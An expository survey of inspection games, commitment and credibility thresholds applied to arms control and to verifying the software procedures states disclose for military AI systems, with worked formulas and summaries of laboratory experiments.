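Dresher's game treats a caught violation as a success for the inspector, B. In the 1960s the mathematician Michael Maschler pointed out that it is also a failure, since B wanted A to comply. Suppose that in the two-day game a caught violation is half as bad for B as an undetected one. B then has less to gain by inspecting, so A can cheat more often before an inspection becomes worthwhile. A now cheats on the first day with probability 2/3, and at some point in the two days with probability 7/9.

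Maschler's remedy was for B to announce its inspection probabilities and bind itself to them, for example by using a roulette wheel that A can examine. The probabilities stay the same, but A now complies as long as B has an inspection left. In equilibrium A is indifferent between complying and cheating, but B can make complying the better choice by making inspection very slightly more likely. In the two-day game, A cheats only after B has used its inspection, which happens in one case out of three, and B's expected loss falls by half.

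B can make this kind of announcement more easily than A, which could hardly announce that it would break a treaty with probability 2/3. But B has to keep inspecting even when it expects to find nothing. B loses the advantage if A suspects that it will quietly drop the inspections to save money.

### What false alarms change

*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing. Unlike a sample in a medical laboratory, A can study B's test before choosing how to act.

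In Avenhaus's treaty model, which leaves out the expense of inspections, B loses nothing by always inspecting if there are no false alarms, and A complies as long as detection is likely enough. False alarms make this arrangement unstable. If A always complied, inspections could produce false accusations but never catch a real violation, so B would prefer to stop inspecting, and A would then cheat.

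With a fixed test that is good enough to deter A whenever B uses it, the equilibrium again includes some cheating. Let $E$ be what a false alarm costs B, $S$ the harm B avoids by catching a real violation, and $f$ the false alarm rate. A cheats with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{S}{E}\cdot\dfrac{d}{f}}$$

With $S=10$, $E=1$, a 90% detection probability and a 5% false alarm rate, A cheats about 0.6% of the time. If the false alarm rate rises to 20%, A cheats about 2.2% of the time. If the false alarm rate stays at 5% but catching a violation saves B only 1 ($S=1$), because the damage is already done, A cheats about 5.3% of the time.

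False alarms also raise the deterrence threshold, because they make honesty less attractive. If a false alarm costs an honest A an amount $K$, B needs

$$d > \frac{G+fK}{G+L}$$

With $G=10$, $L=40$ and $K=20$, a 5% false alarm rate raises the threshold from 20% to 22%, and a 30% rate raises it to 32%.

Avenhaus restores compliance by having B always inspect and announce how sensitive its alarm will be. B chooses the lowest false alarm rate at which A no longer gains by cheating, and A complies. If the arrangement works perfectly, every alarm is false, but B must keep treating alarms as though they might be real, because A could cheat safely if B began to ignore them.

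### Four stages or one

Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman's estimate in the Mershon Center paper, that a secret weapon would escape detection only about 6% of the time, rested on a 50% chance of finding it at each of four stages. Those chances are independent only if success in hiding one stage tells us nothing about the next. A government that has learned which satellites are overhead, or has recruited someone inside the other side's intelligence service, can use the same advantage throughout. Suppose that in half of all cases A conceals its programme well and B has a 20% chance of detecting each stage, while in the other half A conceals it badly and the chance is 80%. The average chance at each stage is still 50%, but A now escapes at all four stages about 21% of the time:

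$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.8^4) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.2^4) \approx 0.206$$

If good concealment defeated every check and bad concealment defeated none, A would escape half the time. The resulting 50% chance of detection would still deter the violation with a 20% threshold. The violation with a gain of 1,000 has a threshold of about 96%, so even the detection probability of about 94% from the original calculation is too low. B would need a fifth independent stage to deter it.

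The number of stages at which a violation can be detected also depends on the type of violation. Milburn and Watman conceded that the Soviet Union might secretly deploy perhaps 100 missiles of an existing type. Such missiles need no new development or testing, so only production and deployment could be observed. With a 50% chance of detection at each of these stages, the violation would go undetected 25% of the time.

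Without A's cooperation, B might observe none of the stages of a software change, even if the change passes through as many as a missile does. Engineers write the new version, test it in simulation, get it approved, distribute it and load it. The writing, testing and approval can all happen inside one building, and distribution may take seconds over a network that B cannot see. If A agreed to a hash check or to attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of which software it has loaded, B would have one chance to notice the change, at loading.

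The two governments could agree to add more stages, such as notice of every update, a separate official's signature and a delay of several days before a new version took control. These would help only if A had to evade each one in a different way. If a single commander controlled the notices, the signatures and the machines, one order could defeat all three safeguards.

A violation that required A to train a large new model would be easier to detect. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that such training needs many chips, a lot of power and close coordination, and can leave evidence before the model is finished. But he adds that if monitors discover a prohibited training run after its owner has copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning. A might also obtain a forbidden procedure without new training, by changing a few lines of code around a model it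 was allowed to have.

### Detection without a response

Every calculation so far assumes that A suffers a loss when B catches it cheating. Fred Iklé, an American strategist, questioned that assumption in *After Detection* (1961). In a 1961 passage quoted in Ranger's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* (1987), he argued that a violator would fear discovery only if its gain were "outweighed by the loss he may suffer from the victim's reaction to it". He expected democratic governments to find such reactions politically difficult.

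His point fits easily into the formula. If $r$ is the chance that B responds effectively after detecting a violation, and A keeps its gain when B does nothing, then deterrence requires

$$d \times r > \frac{G}{G+L}$$

To deter the violation with a 20% threshold, B must detect more than 80% of violations if the chance of a response is 25%. If the chance of a response is 10%, even perfect detection will not deter A. For the violation with a gain of 1,000, both detection and response must be nearly certain. The United States took years to settle on an effective response to the Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile, which suggests that governments should not assume $r$ is close to 1.

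Iklé's earlier RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), distinguishes four possible consequences: a reaction by world opinion, a political reaction by the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and measures that go further. If B stops at restoring the situation and only takes away A's gain, then $L$ is zero and the threshold is 100%. A then has little reason not to try, since failure leaves it no worse off apart from what it spent on the attempt. Nitze's condition that a response should deny the cheater the benefit would protect the United States, but deterrence also requires A to lose something.

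Ranger wanted to make the response more certain by preparing it in advance. Under his plan for the INF Treaty, Congress would fund countermeasures before any violation. Each stage of American missile cuts would require the president to find that the Soviets were complying and two-thirds of the Senate to endorse that finding. He cited an American law of the 1930s that authorised replacement battleships only if another treaty power began building them. President Roosevelt found that one had, and the United States built two. Britain, by contrast, measured an Italian cruiser under repair at Gibraltar in 1936, found it at least 10% over the treaty limit, and did nothing for fear of offending Italy.

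Ranger's plan would have raised $r$, but it could also have produced more false alarms. Thirty-four senators could have stopped the cuts by refusing to endorse a finding of compliance, whatever the evidence. An honest Soviet Union would then have had less reason to comply.

### When access is a threat

B might try to reach a 96% detection probability by asking for more access, but even an honest A may have good reason to refuse. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspection often reveals military weaknesses along with compliance. In their model, B needs enough access to deter A from cheating, and it needs more when A is more tempted to cheat. But if A grants too much access, B would rather use what it has learned to attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. If B needs more access than A can safely grant, no agreement is possible.

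Suppose A can safely give B enough access for a 70% chance of detecting a violation. They could then make an agreement that requires a 20% chance of detection, but not one that requires 96%. A may therefore be unable to safely let B check for the most dangerous violations.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's main example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. This left other governments unsure whether the programmes had ended, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain also resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreements of that period limited large warships, which governments could count through espionage alone.

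The model also implies that the two sides could always reach an agreement, however great A's temptation to cheat, if inspection revealed only whether A was complying. With perfect monitoring, B would see any cheating at once and could respond as well as it could have without an agreement. This condition is hard to meet for software. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit without inspections than cyber weapons of similar effect, because ships are large and easy to tell from civilian vessels.

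How much an inspection reveals depends on what else is at the site. A's command centre may hold its alert plans, its sensor data and the locations of its forces, so an inspector who came to check the software might learn how to disable the whole system. Daley proposes that monitoring should separate evidence of compliance from other secrets, and let the inspected state confirm what the monitors have collected and kept. He considers it unproven that this can work against a hostile state when large AI computers are being monitored. He also warns that better analysis helps B extract secrets as well as detect violations. If B's methods improve, A might offer less data, which could leave B no more certain than before.

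## Game theory of disclosed decision rules: how sure a rival must be

Inspection models give the probability of detection needed to deter A from cheating. B also has to decide whether to act on the procedure A has disclosed. B might stand its forces down because the procedure never strikes first, or drop a planned attack because the procedure always retaliates. How sure B needs to be depends on what it would lose by believing a false disclosure and by disbelieving a true one.

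### Commitments the rival cannot see

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that a bargainer can gain by giving up freedom of choice, provided the other side knows about it. He imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth, so a seller who learns of the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling called an unseen commitment "a needless surrender of flexibility". A seller who has not heard of the bet will hold out for more, and the buyer will lose a house he wanted.

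A's automatic retaliation has the same weakness. If B does not know about it or does not believe in it, B may attack, and A's missiles will then launch even though the threat failed to deter B. Schelling also described two bargainers who commit themselves by letter. If each signs before the other's letter arrives, they are bound to incompatible positions. Two states could make the same mistake by installing automatic procedures before disclosing them.

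Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, take from Schelling's work the conditions that a commitment must be irreversible and that the rival must learn of it reliably. Irreversibility is hard to achieve in software, because A can replace its procedure in minutes. A deployment proof partly makes up for this if B can repeat the check often enough to notice a replacement.

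The two clauses of A's procedure also tempt A in different ways. The clause about never striking first is a promise, and the clause about retaliation is a threat. Schelling (1980) points out in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a promise is a burden to whoever makes it when it succeeds, while a threat is a burden when it fails. If B believes the promise and stands down, A has to pass up a surprise attack every day, whereas A never has to carry out a threat that B believes.

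### Programs that read each other

Computer scientists have studied the case where the rival can see the commitment perfectly. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considers players who submit computer programs instead of choosing actions. Each program can read the other's text before deciding what to do.

Suppose A and B each choose between standing down and staying on alert. Each gets 3 if both stand down and 1 if both stay on alert. If only one stands down, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Staying on alert is better for each side whatever the other does, so in an ordinary one-off game both stay on alert, even though both would do better if both stood down.

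Suppose both governments submit a program that stands down if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise stays on alert. The two texts match, so both sides stand down and get 3. If A submits anything else, B's program stays on alert and A gets at most 1. Neither government can gain by changing only its own program, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

Tennenholtz proves that this works for every prisoner's dilemma. A second theorem covers any game with finitely many players and actions. In these games, programs that read each other can support any combination of strategies that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Cooperation is therefore possible but not guaranteed, because two programs that always stay on alert are also in equilibrium, and so are some arrangements that give one side nearly all the benefit.

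Requiring identical text is a serious practical weakness, because two armed forces would not run the same code and a single extra space would keep both sides on alert. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, considers the arrangement fragile and unlikely to arise in practice, and proposes a more robust program.

A may not need to disclose the full text of its procedure, either. In *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts*, Wärneryd (2014) lets each player see only the broad class of the other's rule. He proves that for any two-player game with finitely many actions, the classes can be set up so that the players get arbitrarily close to any of the payoffs in Tennenholtz's second theorem. In principle, A could therefore prove that its procedure belongs to the class of rules that never strike first, while keeping secret how it chooses targets.

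Tennenholtz's result also depends on both players submitting their programs to an agreed machine that runs the same texts it compares. Military rivals have no such machine, so they need a deployment proof to show that the disclosed program is the one running. Without it, A could show B the agreed program while running one that stays on alert, and get a payoff of 4 if B doesn't discover the switch in time. If B discovers it in time with probability $d$, A's expected payoff is $4(1-d)+d$, which is less than the 3 it gets from honesty only when $d$ exceeds one-third.

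### Bagwell's objection

A slightly imperfect proof of a commitment can be much less useful than a perfect one. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) models a first player who commits to an action and a second who observes it with a small chance of error. Even a very small chance of error can eliminate the advantage of committing first.

*Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) gives the payoffs for Bagwell's example. In the table below, A either binds itself to a tough policy or stays free, and B yields or resists. A's payoff is listed first.

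| | B yields | B resists |
|---|---|---|
| A binds itself | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| A stays free | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the two sides choose at the same time, A stays free, because that is better for it whatever B does. B then resists, and each gets 4. If A moves first and B sees its choice perfectly, A does better by binding itself, because B's best reply is then to yield. A gets 5, so the power to commit is worth 1 to A.

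If the report B receives about A's choice is wrong 1% of the time, there is no longer an equilibrium in which A certainly binds itself and B yields. In such an equilibrium, B would be certain that A had bound itself, so it would treat any report to the contrary as a mistake and yield regardless of the report. But then A would do better to stay free and get 6. The only equilibrium in which neither side randomises is the original outcome of 4 each.

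This follows from Bayes' rule, under which no evidence can change a belief that starts at 100%. If B were completely sure that A would keep its promise not to strike first, B would dismiss every alarm from its check on A's software, and A could install the exception safely. In Bagwell's example, A's commitment benefits A and harms B. The argument depends only on B's best reply to each of A's choices, so it would also hold if the commitment benefited both sides.

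The result is a theorem and does not depend on the figures in the table. As Huck and Müller explain, it holds whenever B has a single best reply to each of A's possible actions. It applies only to pure strategies, in which neither player randomises.

### How the value of commitment comes back

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that nothing justifies leaving out mixed strategies, in which players randomise. Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium with an outcome close to the one under perfect observation when the observation error is small.

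In that equilibrium A leaves B a little doubt. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that B's report is wrong. A binds itself with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and stays free otherwise. When B receives a report that A is free, the report is now exactly as likely to be true as false, so B is willing to yield sometimes and resist sometimes. B always yields after a report that A has bound itself. After a report that A is free, it yields with probability

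$$\frac{1-4\varepsilon}{2-4\varepsilon}$$

which is just low enough to leave A indifferent between its two choices.

| Chance of a wrong report | How often A binds itself | How often B yields when told A is free | A's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 49% | 4.99 |
| 10% | 90% | 38% | 4.88 |
| 20% | 80% | 17% | 4.67 |

With a 1% error, A keeps 99% of the value of commitment. The equilibrium disappears if the error exceeds 25%, as Turocy also finds, and A's payoff then falls back to 4. The 25% cut-off depends on the payoffs in the table, but van Damme and Hurkens prove for a wide class of games that the value of commitment returns as the error shrinks.

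The game has a third equilibrium, in which A binds itself only 1% of the time and gets about 4.01, so the theory has to explain why players would settle on the favourable one. Van Damme and Hurkens combine two existing theories of how rational players choose among equilibria and find that the combination selects the favourable equilibrium. Schlag and Oechsler, in *Loss of Commitment*, studied players who learn or adapt over time. Only one of the processes they examined led uniquely to the commitment outcome. Players typically ended up at Bagwell's outcome, even when the error was vanishingly small. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, show that with more than two players, at least one of the perfect-observation outcomes nearly always survives a small error, though not necessarily the one a particular state hoped for.

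A more practical reply is that B is never completely certain what A will do. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, argue that there is always some doubt about a real opponent's rationality, preferences or beliefs, so information about what it has done always has some value. Bagwell's numbers illustrate this. Suppose B thinks there is a 2% chance that A's leaders are the kind who would stay free whatever B did. If reports are wrong 1% of the time, a report that A is free is now true about two times in three, so B resists when it gets one. A can then expect 4.98 if it binds itself and 4.02 if it stays free, so binding itself is now its best choice, and nobody has to randomise.

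In this game, a little distrust, as long as it exceeds the error rate, makes A's commitment valuable because it gives B a reason to take an alarm seriously.

A similar problem arises if B must pay to observe A's action. Morgan and Várdy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, show that in many standard games even a small charge for observing the first player's action leaves the players with the same payoffs as if nobody could observe it. If B already knows what A will do, it has no reason to pay for an inspection, and A then has no reason to keep its commitment. The inspected party faces the same temptation in inspection games. Morgan and Várdy find that commitment regains its value if the players are less than perfectly rational and sometimes make mistakes.

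### Reports that are missing and reports that are wrong

A check can fail by giving a false report or no report, and the difference matters a great deal to Bagwell's argument. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer give an example in which B sees A's choice correctly with probability $p$ and otherwise sees nothing.

In their example A gets 7 if it commits and B responds as A wants, and 6 if there is no commitment. If A abandons the commitment while an uninformed B still relies on it, A gets 10. Abandoning it therefore brings A 6 when B sees and 10 when B does not, so A keeps its commitment if

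$$6p + 10(1-p) \le 7, \quad\text{or}\quad p \ge \tfrac{3}{4}$$

Commitment then works in pure strategies, even though B misses A's choice up to a quarter of the time. Anything B does see is correct, so B cannot dismiss it as a mistake. For $p$ up to two-thirds, the only pure equilibrium is the one without commitment, and for $p$ between two-thirds and three-quarters there is no pure equilibrium.

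The figures depend on the payoffs, but the example suggests that an inspection A cannot fool may support a commitment even if it happens on only three days out of four, provided A cannot tell beforehand which days. With a continuous electronic signal that is right 99% of the time, B has to consider whether each alarm is an error. Real deployment proofs can fail to report or report wrongly, so a designer may have to accept more missing reports to get fewer wrong ones.

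In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2016) also let a player's change of plan leak out only some of the time. To explain why people cooperate in one-off prisoner's dilemmas, they suggest that people believe others can partly see through them. A player who cooperates pays a cost $c$ to give the other player a benefit $b$. It thinks the other player will cooperate with probability $\beta$. If it decides to defect, it thinks the other will notice with probability $\alpha$ and defect in return.

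Cooperating brings the player $\beta b - c$ on average, and defecting brings $(1-\alpha)\beta b$. Cooperation is therefore the better choice if and only if

$$\alpha\beta b > c$$

With a benefit of 10, a cost of 2 and a 90% chance that the other side cooperates, a player needs to think its defection would be noticed at least 22% of the time. If it thinks the other side has only a 40% chance of cooperating, the figure rises to 50%. If it puts that chance at 20%, even certain detection gives it no positive reason to cooperate. Detection deters a player only if the other side has cooperation to withdraw. This fits the Krasnoyarsk case, where the United States had a new arms treaty to withhold.

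Capraro and Halpern prove a similar condition for a group of $N$ players who contribute to a common pool. If each dollar contributed returns $\rho$ to every member, a player should contribute when $\alpha\beta\rho(N-1) > 1-\rho$. With a 20% chance that each other member notices a defection ($\alpha$), an 80% chance that each cooperates ($\beta$), and a return of 50 cents, a player should contribute in a group of eight but not in a group of seven. Extra observers might help a military AI agreement among many states in the same way, if they observed independently and each was prepared to respond.

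These conditions are theorems about what a player should do given its beliefs, which need not be accurate. Capraro and Halpern stress that it does not matter what the other player would actually do. They cite evidence that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. Similarly, a government that overestimated B's intelligence services would comply, but only until it learned how little they could detect.

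### How much belief deters an attack

The retaliation clause works if B expects to lose by attacking, so the deterrence threshold from the inspection models applies, with B now in the position of the cheater. Suppose an unanswered attack gains B 10, an answered attack costs it 100, and leaving A alone brings it zero. If $q$ is the chance B gives to retaliation, an attack is a bad idea when

$$q > \frac{10}{10+100} \approx 9\%$$

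The credibility threshold is the minimum probability a rival must assign to the disclosed procedure actually running before the rival does better by acting on the disclosure. Here it is about 9%, if A would never retaliate under any other procedure. Schelling derived the same formula. If the rival gains 1 when A does not retaliate and loses $X$ when A does, the chance of retaliation must exceed $1/(1+X)$ to deter the rival, which is 1/11 when $X$ is 10.

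Even less confidence in the disclosure may be enough to deter B if A's leaders might retaliate without the procedure. If B thinks there is a 5% chance that they would, 4% confidence in the procedure is enough. If B puts that chance at 10%, it is already deterred and the disclosure adds nothing.

Since so little retaliation is enough, A might prefer a procedure that retaliates only some of the time. Schelling observed that a threat can fail for reasons the threatener can't control, such as a misjudged opponent or a message that never arrives, and A must then carry it out. He suggested scaling the threat down by using a lottery to decide whether to retaliate. Suppose retaliating would harm A 100 times as much as deterring B would benefit it. A then has to balance two requirements.

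| Chance that the procedure retaliates | Belief B needs in the procedure | Highest chance of failure at which the threat is worth making |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 18% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 45% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 91% | 9.1% |

A milder procedure is less dangerous when deterrence fails, but B has to be surer that it is running. Unless A can offer strong proof, it may have to threaten certain retaliation rather than leave retaliation to a lottery. If A used the lottery, it would also have to convince B that the random device was genuine.

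### How much belief makes it safe to stand down

The restraint clause asks more of B. Suppose standing down saves B 10 if A does not strike and costs it 1,000 if A does. If $r$ is the chance that A strikes, B should stand down only when

$$\frac{r}{1-r} < \frac{10}{1{,}000}$$

so $r$ must be below about 1%. Schelling gives this rule in a footnote on surprise attack: the odds that the other side will attack must be lower than the cost of wrongly attacking it divided by the cost of wrongly holding back. His rule concerns whether to strike first, but it applies equally to whether to stay on alert.

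If A would certainly strike whenever it was running some other procedure, B must be about 99% sure that the disclosed one is running. B rarely has reason to think that badly of A. Let $s$ be the chance that A would strike under another procedure. The overall chance of a strike is then $(1-q)s$, where $q$ is now B's belief that the disclosed procedure is running, and the threshold falls as $s$ falls:

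| Chance that A would strike under another procedure | Belief B needs before standing down |
|---|---|
| 100% | 99% |
| 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 5% | 80% |
| 2% | 50% |
| Under 1% | No proof needed |

In the top row, a check that raised B's confidence from 90% to 98.8% would leave it just short of the threshold, even though the check would be far stronger than deterrence requires. In the 5% row, B could have stood down before the check, at 90% confidence.

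The inequalities hold for any payoffs, as long as B maximizes its average payoff, but the percentages depend on the payoffs chosen. In Schelling's illustration, mutual peace is worth 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and being caught by surprise −0.5. Each side can then tolerate up to a 50% chance that the other will attack irrationally. Nobody can measure a government's payoffs in a nuclear crisis, so the 99% figure illustrates how demanding the restraint clause can be and should not serve as a standard for negotiators.

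B can also change its own payoffs. If it stood down only part of its force, it might save 5 and limit the damage from a surprise attack to 100. It could then tolerate a strike risk of almost 5%, so it would need about 95% confidence even in the worst case. B could start with that step and go further as its confidence grew.

### When the two clauses interact

The 9% threshold assumed that B was safe if it left A alone. If B fears a first strike, it also risks a loss by waiting. Suppose attacking first would remove that risk and leave B facing only whatever retaliation A could still carry out. If B sees a 1% chance of a strike that would inflict a loss of 1,000, its expected loss from waiting is 10, and the probability it must assign to retaliation to be deterred rises from 9% to 18%. With a 5% chance of a strike, that probability rises to 55%. At 10%, B would expect to lose no more by attacking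 than by waiting, even if retaliation were certain. A credible threat to retaliate could therefore fail to deter B if B doubts A's promise not to strike first.

Schelling asked whether two sides' fears of attack would compound, with each side becoming more likely to attack because it thought the other was. In his basic model they do not, provided both sides know the chance that the other will attack irrationally. If that chance is below a threshold, neither side attacks out of fear, and if it is above the threshold, both attack. Near the threshold, a small fall in confidence that the other side will hold back can therefore lead both to attack.

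He did find a spiral when he added imperfect warning systems. A side that fears attack will make its warning system quicker to sound the alarm, so that side becomes more likely to attack by mistake. The other side then has more to fear and does the same. A false alarm from B's check on A's software could start such a spiral if B responded by making its missiles quicker to launch.

The thresholds also affect how much Bagwell's objection matters. Suppose B's check on A's software gives a wrong result 1% of the time, whichever procedure A is running, and that A is certain to strike if it is not running the procedure it disclosed. Under the restraint clause, B should then respond to an alarm if there is even a 1% chance that it is real. B would ignore an alarm only if it had been more than 99.99% sure before the check that A was complying. No government is likely to be that sure, so A cannot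 count on B to dismiss an alarm.

A has more room to depart from the retaliation clause. After an alarm suggesting that A has switched off its retaliation, B should attack only if it is more than about 91% sure that the alarm is real. For an alarm from the same check to make B that sure, B would have to start with at least a 9% suspicion that the retaliation was off. If B's initial suspicion were lower, A could secretly remove the automatic retaliation, perhaps because it feared an accident, and still deter B. Because B needs so little confidence in the threat to be deterred, A can easily make the threat credible but can also easily fake it.

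### Healey's two percentages

Denis Healey, a former British defence minister, said it took only "5 percent credibility of American retaliation" to deter the Soviets from attacking Europe, but 95% to reassure the allies (quoted in Santoro and Glosserman, 2016, *Healey is Wrong*).

Healey's figures were a quip, but they fit the formulas. A 5% threshold for deterrence is right if the Soviet Union would lose 19 times as much from retaliation as it would gain from an unanswered attack. A 95% threshold for reassurance is right if an ally relying on the promise would lose 19 times as much if the promise failed as it would save if the promise held. Healey compared two audiences for one threat, while under A's procedure one audience faces both a threat and a promise. In both cases, the higher threshold applies when a party makes itself vulnerable by believing what it is told.

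Santoro and Glosserman argue that the remark no longer fits. They say that in 2016 America's allies believed the United States would defend them but doubted that its competitors believed this. A Japanese participant in one discussion was confident that the United States would respond to a North Korean attack, but said he would not care because he would be dead. An ally in that position wants the attack prevented, so its reassurance depends partly on what the potential attacker believes.

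They also wrote about smaller provocations, such as patrols in disputed waters, that do not normally bring a military response. Deterring these can require a high chance of response. If B gains 10 from an unanswered provocation but loses 5 if A responds, the chance of a response must exceed 67% to deter B. A procedure that B is 20% sure A is running might therefore deter B from a missile attack but not from sending patrols into disputed waters.

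## Laboratory experiments on imperfectly observed commitments and inspections

A binds itself at very different rates in Bagwell's pure-strategy equilibrium and in the mixed equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens favour, so even a small experiment can show which is closer to what people do.

### Commitments seen through noise

Huck and Müller ran such an experiment at Humboldt University in Berlin in early 1998, with 142 participants, most of them economics students. Half played A and half played B. The payoffs, in German marks, gave each side the same best replies as in Bagwell's example:

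| | B yields | B resists |
|---|---|---|
| A binds itself | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| A stays free | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The instructions called the choices simply "left" and "right". In the noisy versions, A put its choice inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips. At a noise level of 1%, the experimenters wrote the wrong choice on the outside if A drew chip 100, and at 10% they did so for any chip from 91 to 100. B read the outside, made its own choice and only then opened the envelope. Nobody met the same opponent twice, so players could not build a reputation.

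| Version | A binds itself, first round | A binds itself, last round | Average over all rounds | Mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise, 5 rounds | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 77% | Not needed (theory predicts 100%) |
| 1% noise, 5 rounds | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 83% | 99% |
| 10% noise, 5 rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 51% | 90% |
| 10% noise, 10 rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 71% | 90% |

Bagwell's pure equilibrium predicts that no players in A's role will bind themselves in any of the three noisy versions. With 10% noise, most did stay free at first, but they switched to binding themselves as they gained experience. Huck and Müller added the ten-round session to see whether this trend would continue. In each of its last three rounds, the same two players were the only ones who stayed free. They said afterwards that binding themselves seemed riskier because it exposed them to the worst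 payoff, 1.60 marks. The published article, which covers four versions of the game, also finds no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

The support for the mixed equilibrium is weaker. A result of 9 out of 11 is compatible with 90%, but also with a true rate as low as about 50%. B's behaviour fits the equilibrium less well. After a report that A was free, B should have yielded 49% of the time with 1% noise and 38% with 10% noise, but over all the noisy rounds B yielded after only 14 of 102 such reports.

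B had good reason to take these reports seriously, because 92 of the 102 were true. Only half would have been true in the mixed equilibrium, but more players stayed free than that equilibrium predicts. This resembles the doubt about real opponents that Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer describe, and it gave A a reason to bind itself. Given how B responded in the two sessions with 10% noise, binding was worth about 4.3 marks on average and staying free about 3.8.

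Oddly, players bound themselves less often with perfect observation than with 1% noise. Huck and Müller suspect that players were bored, because the game without noise was very simple and a bad experience could explain only three of the 23 decisions not to bind themselves. Some players may also have wanted to share the gains more evenly. Either explanation is more plausible than the idea that a little noise strengthens a commitment.

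### How hard people push

In the Berlin game, A could only bind itself or stay free. A real government also chooses how much to demand. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, gave pairs of players 12 euros to divide. The proposer offered a split, which the responder could accept or reject. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing.

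In one version the responder could first commit, visibly and irrevocably, to a minimum share. A purely selfish responder should demand 10 euros, because the proposer would get only 2 without a deal. But responders demanded only about half the money. They were also less aggressive than proposers in the ordinary version of the game, who faced the same incentives.

In another version both players could commit at the same time, which risks the deadlock of Schelling's two letters. Proposers had nothing to gain by committing, but they did so anyway, also to about half the money. In the later rounds players shared out nearly all the money in both versions with commitment, while rejections remained common in the version without it. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain the pattern. Two nuclear powers could not count on the same result, because an equal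 division of military risk may not be as obvious to them as an equal split of 12 euros is to two players.

Chlaß and Miettinen describe two earlier experiments that are closer to the problem of A's software. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) let one side bargain through a delegate whose incentives the other side could see, and found that this helped whichever side sent the delegate. A disclosed procedure is a delegate of this kind if B can be sure that the procedure is actually doing the bargaining. Chen and colleagues (2024) let responders choose what it would cost them to back down. Proposers conceded more when the cost was high enough to make backing down irrational, yet many responders chose a lower cost.

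### Paying to look

The players in Berlin got their reports free. In theory, even a small charge can destroy the value of commitment, because B will not pay to confirm what it has already deduced. Morgan and Várdy studied this problem with human subjects in *An experimental study of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (2004) and mathematically in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (2005). The second paper shows that whether commitment keeps its value depends on what B pays to see. A long jumper may know how hard a rival will try and still want to know how far the rival jumped, because luck affects the distance. B might likewise refuse to pay for a hash check if it was already certain which software A had installed, but still pay for a trial of how a trained model behaves.

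Experiments on inspection games show how often people pay to inspect someone who may be cheating. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, studied 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz. Then, in each of 30 rounds, half of them could steal from one another, and the other half were inspectors, each assigned to one possible thief. A theft earned the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. An inspection cost 5 points and always revealed a theft if there was one, which earned the inspector 10 points.

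A thief who was caught kept the 5 points but paid a fine, which was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the other half. Stealing therefore loses points on average when the chance of inspection exceeds 5/6 (83%) under the low fine and 5/25 (20%) under the high one. Inspecting gains points on average when more than half the possible thieves steal, whatever the fine. In equilibrium, a higher fine should therefore make inspectors look much less often and leave theft at 50%. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, points out that this could explain why many field studies find no effect of harsher punishment on crime.

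| Fine | Inspection, predicted | Inspection, observed | Theft, predicted | Theft, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 83% | Less than predicted | 50% | More than predicted |
| 25 points | 20% | More than predicted | 50% | Less than predicted |

Rauhut and Junker found that the higher fine reduced inspection, but by less than the theory predicts, and also reduced theft. Both effects appeared whether the low fine or the high one came first. They attribute these effects to limited rationality, using simulated players who misjudge what others are doing or make random errors in their own decisions. They take the results to suggest that real people do both.

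Most of the discrepancy seems to come from the inspectors. Under the high fine, they inspected often enough to make stealing unprofitable on average, so the thieves were right to steal less. But with fewer than half of the thieves stealing, an inspection cost more on average than it earned, and the inspectors still kept inspecting. Maschler wanted B to commit itself to this behaviour, and some people apparently do it without a commitment. If officials behave the same way, a heavier penalty would deter A more than the equilibrium suggests, because B would not cut its inspections as far as it could.

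The experiment cannot separate A's response to the fine from its response to the chance of detection, because the inspectors set that chance and changed it when the fine changed. The experiment also did not include missed violations or false alarms.

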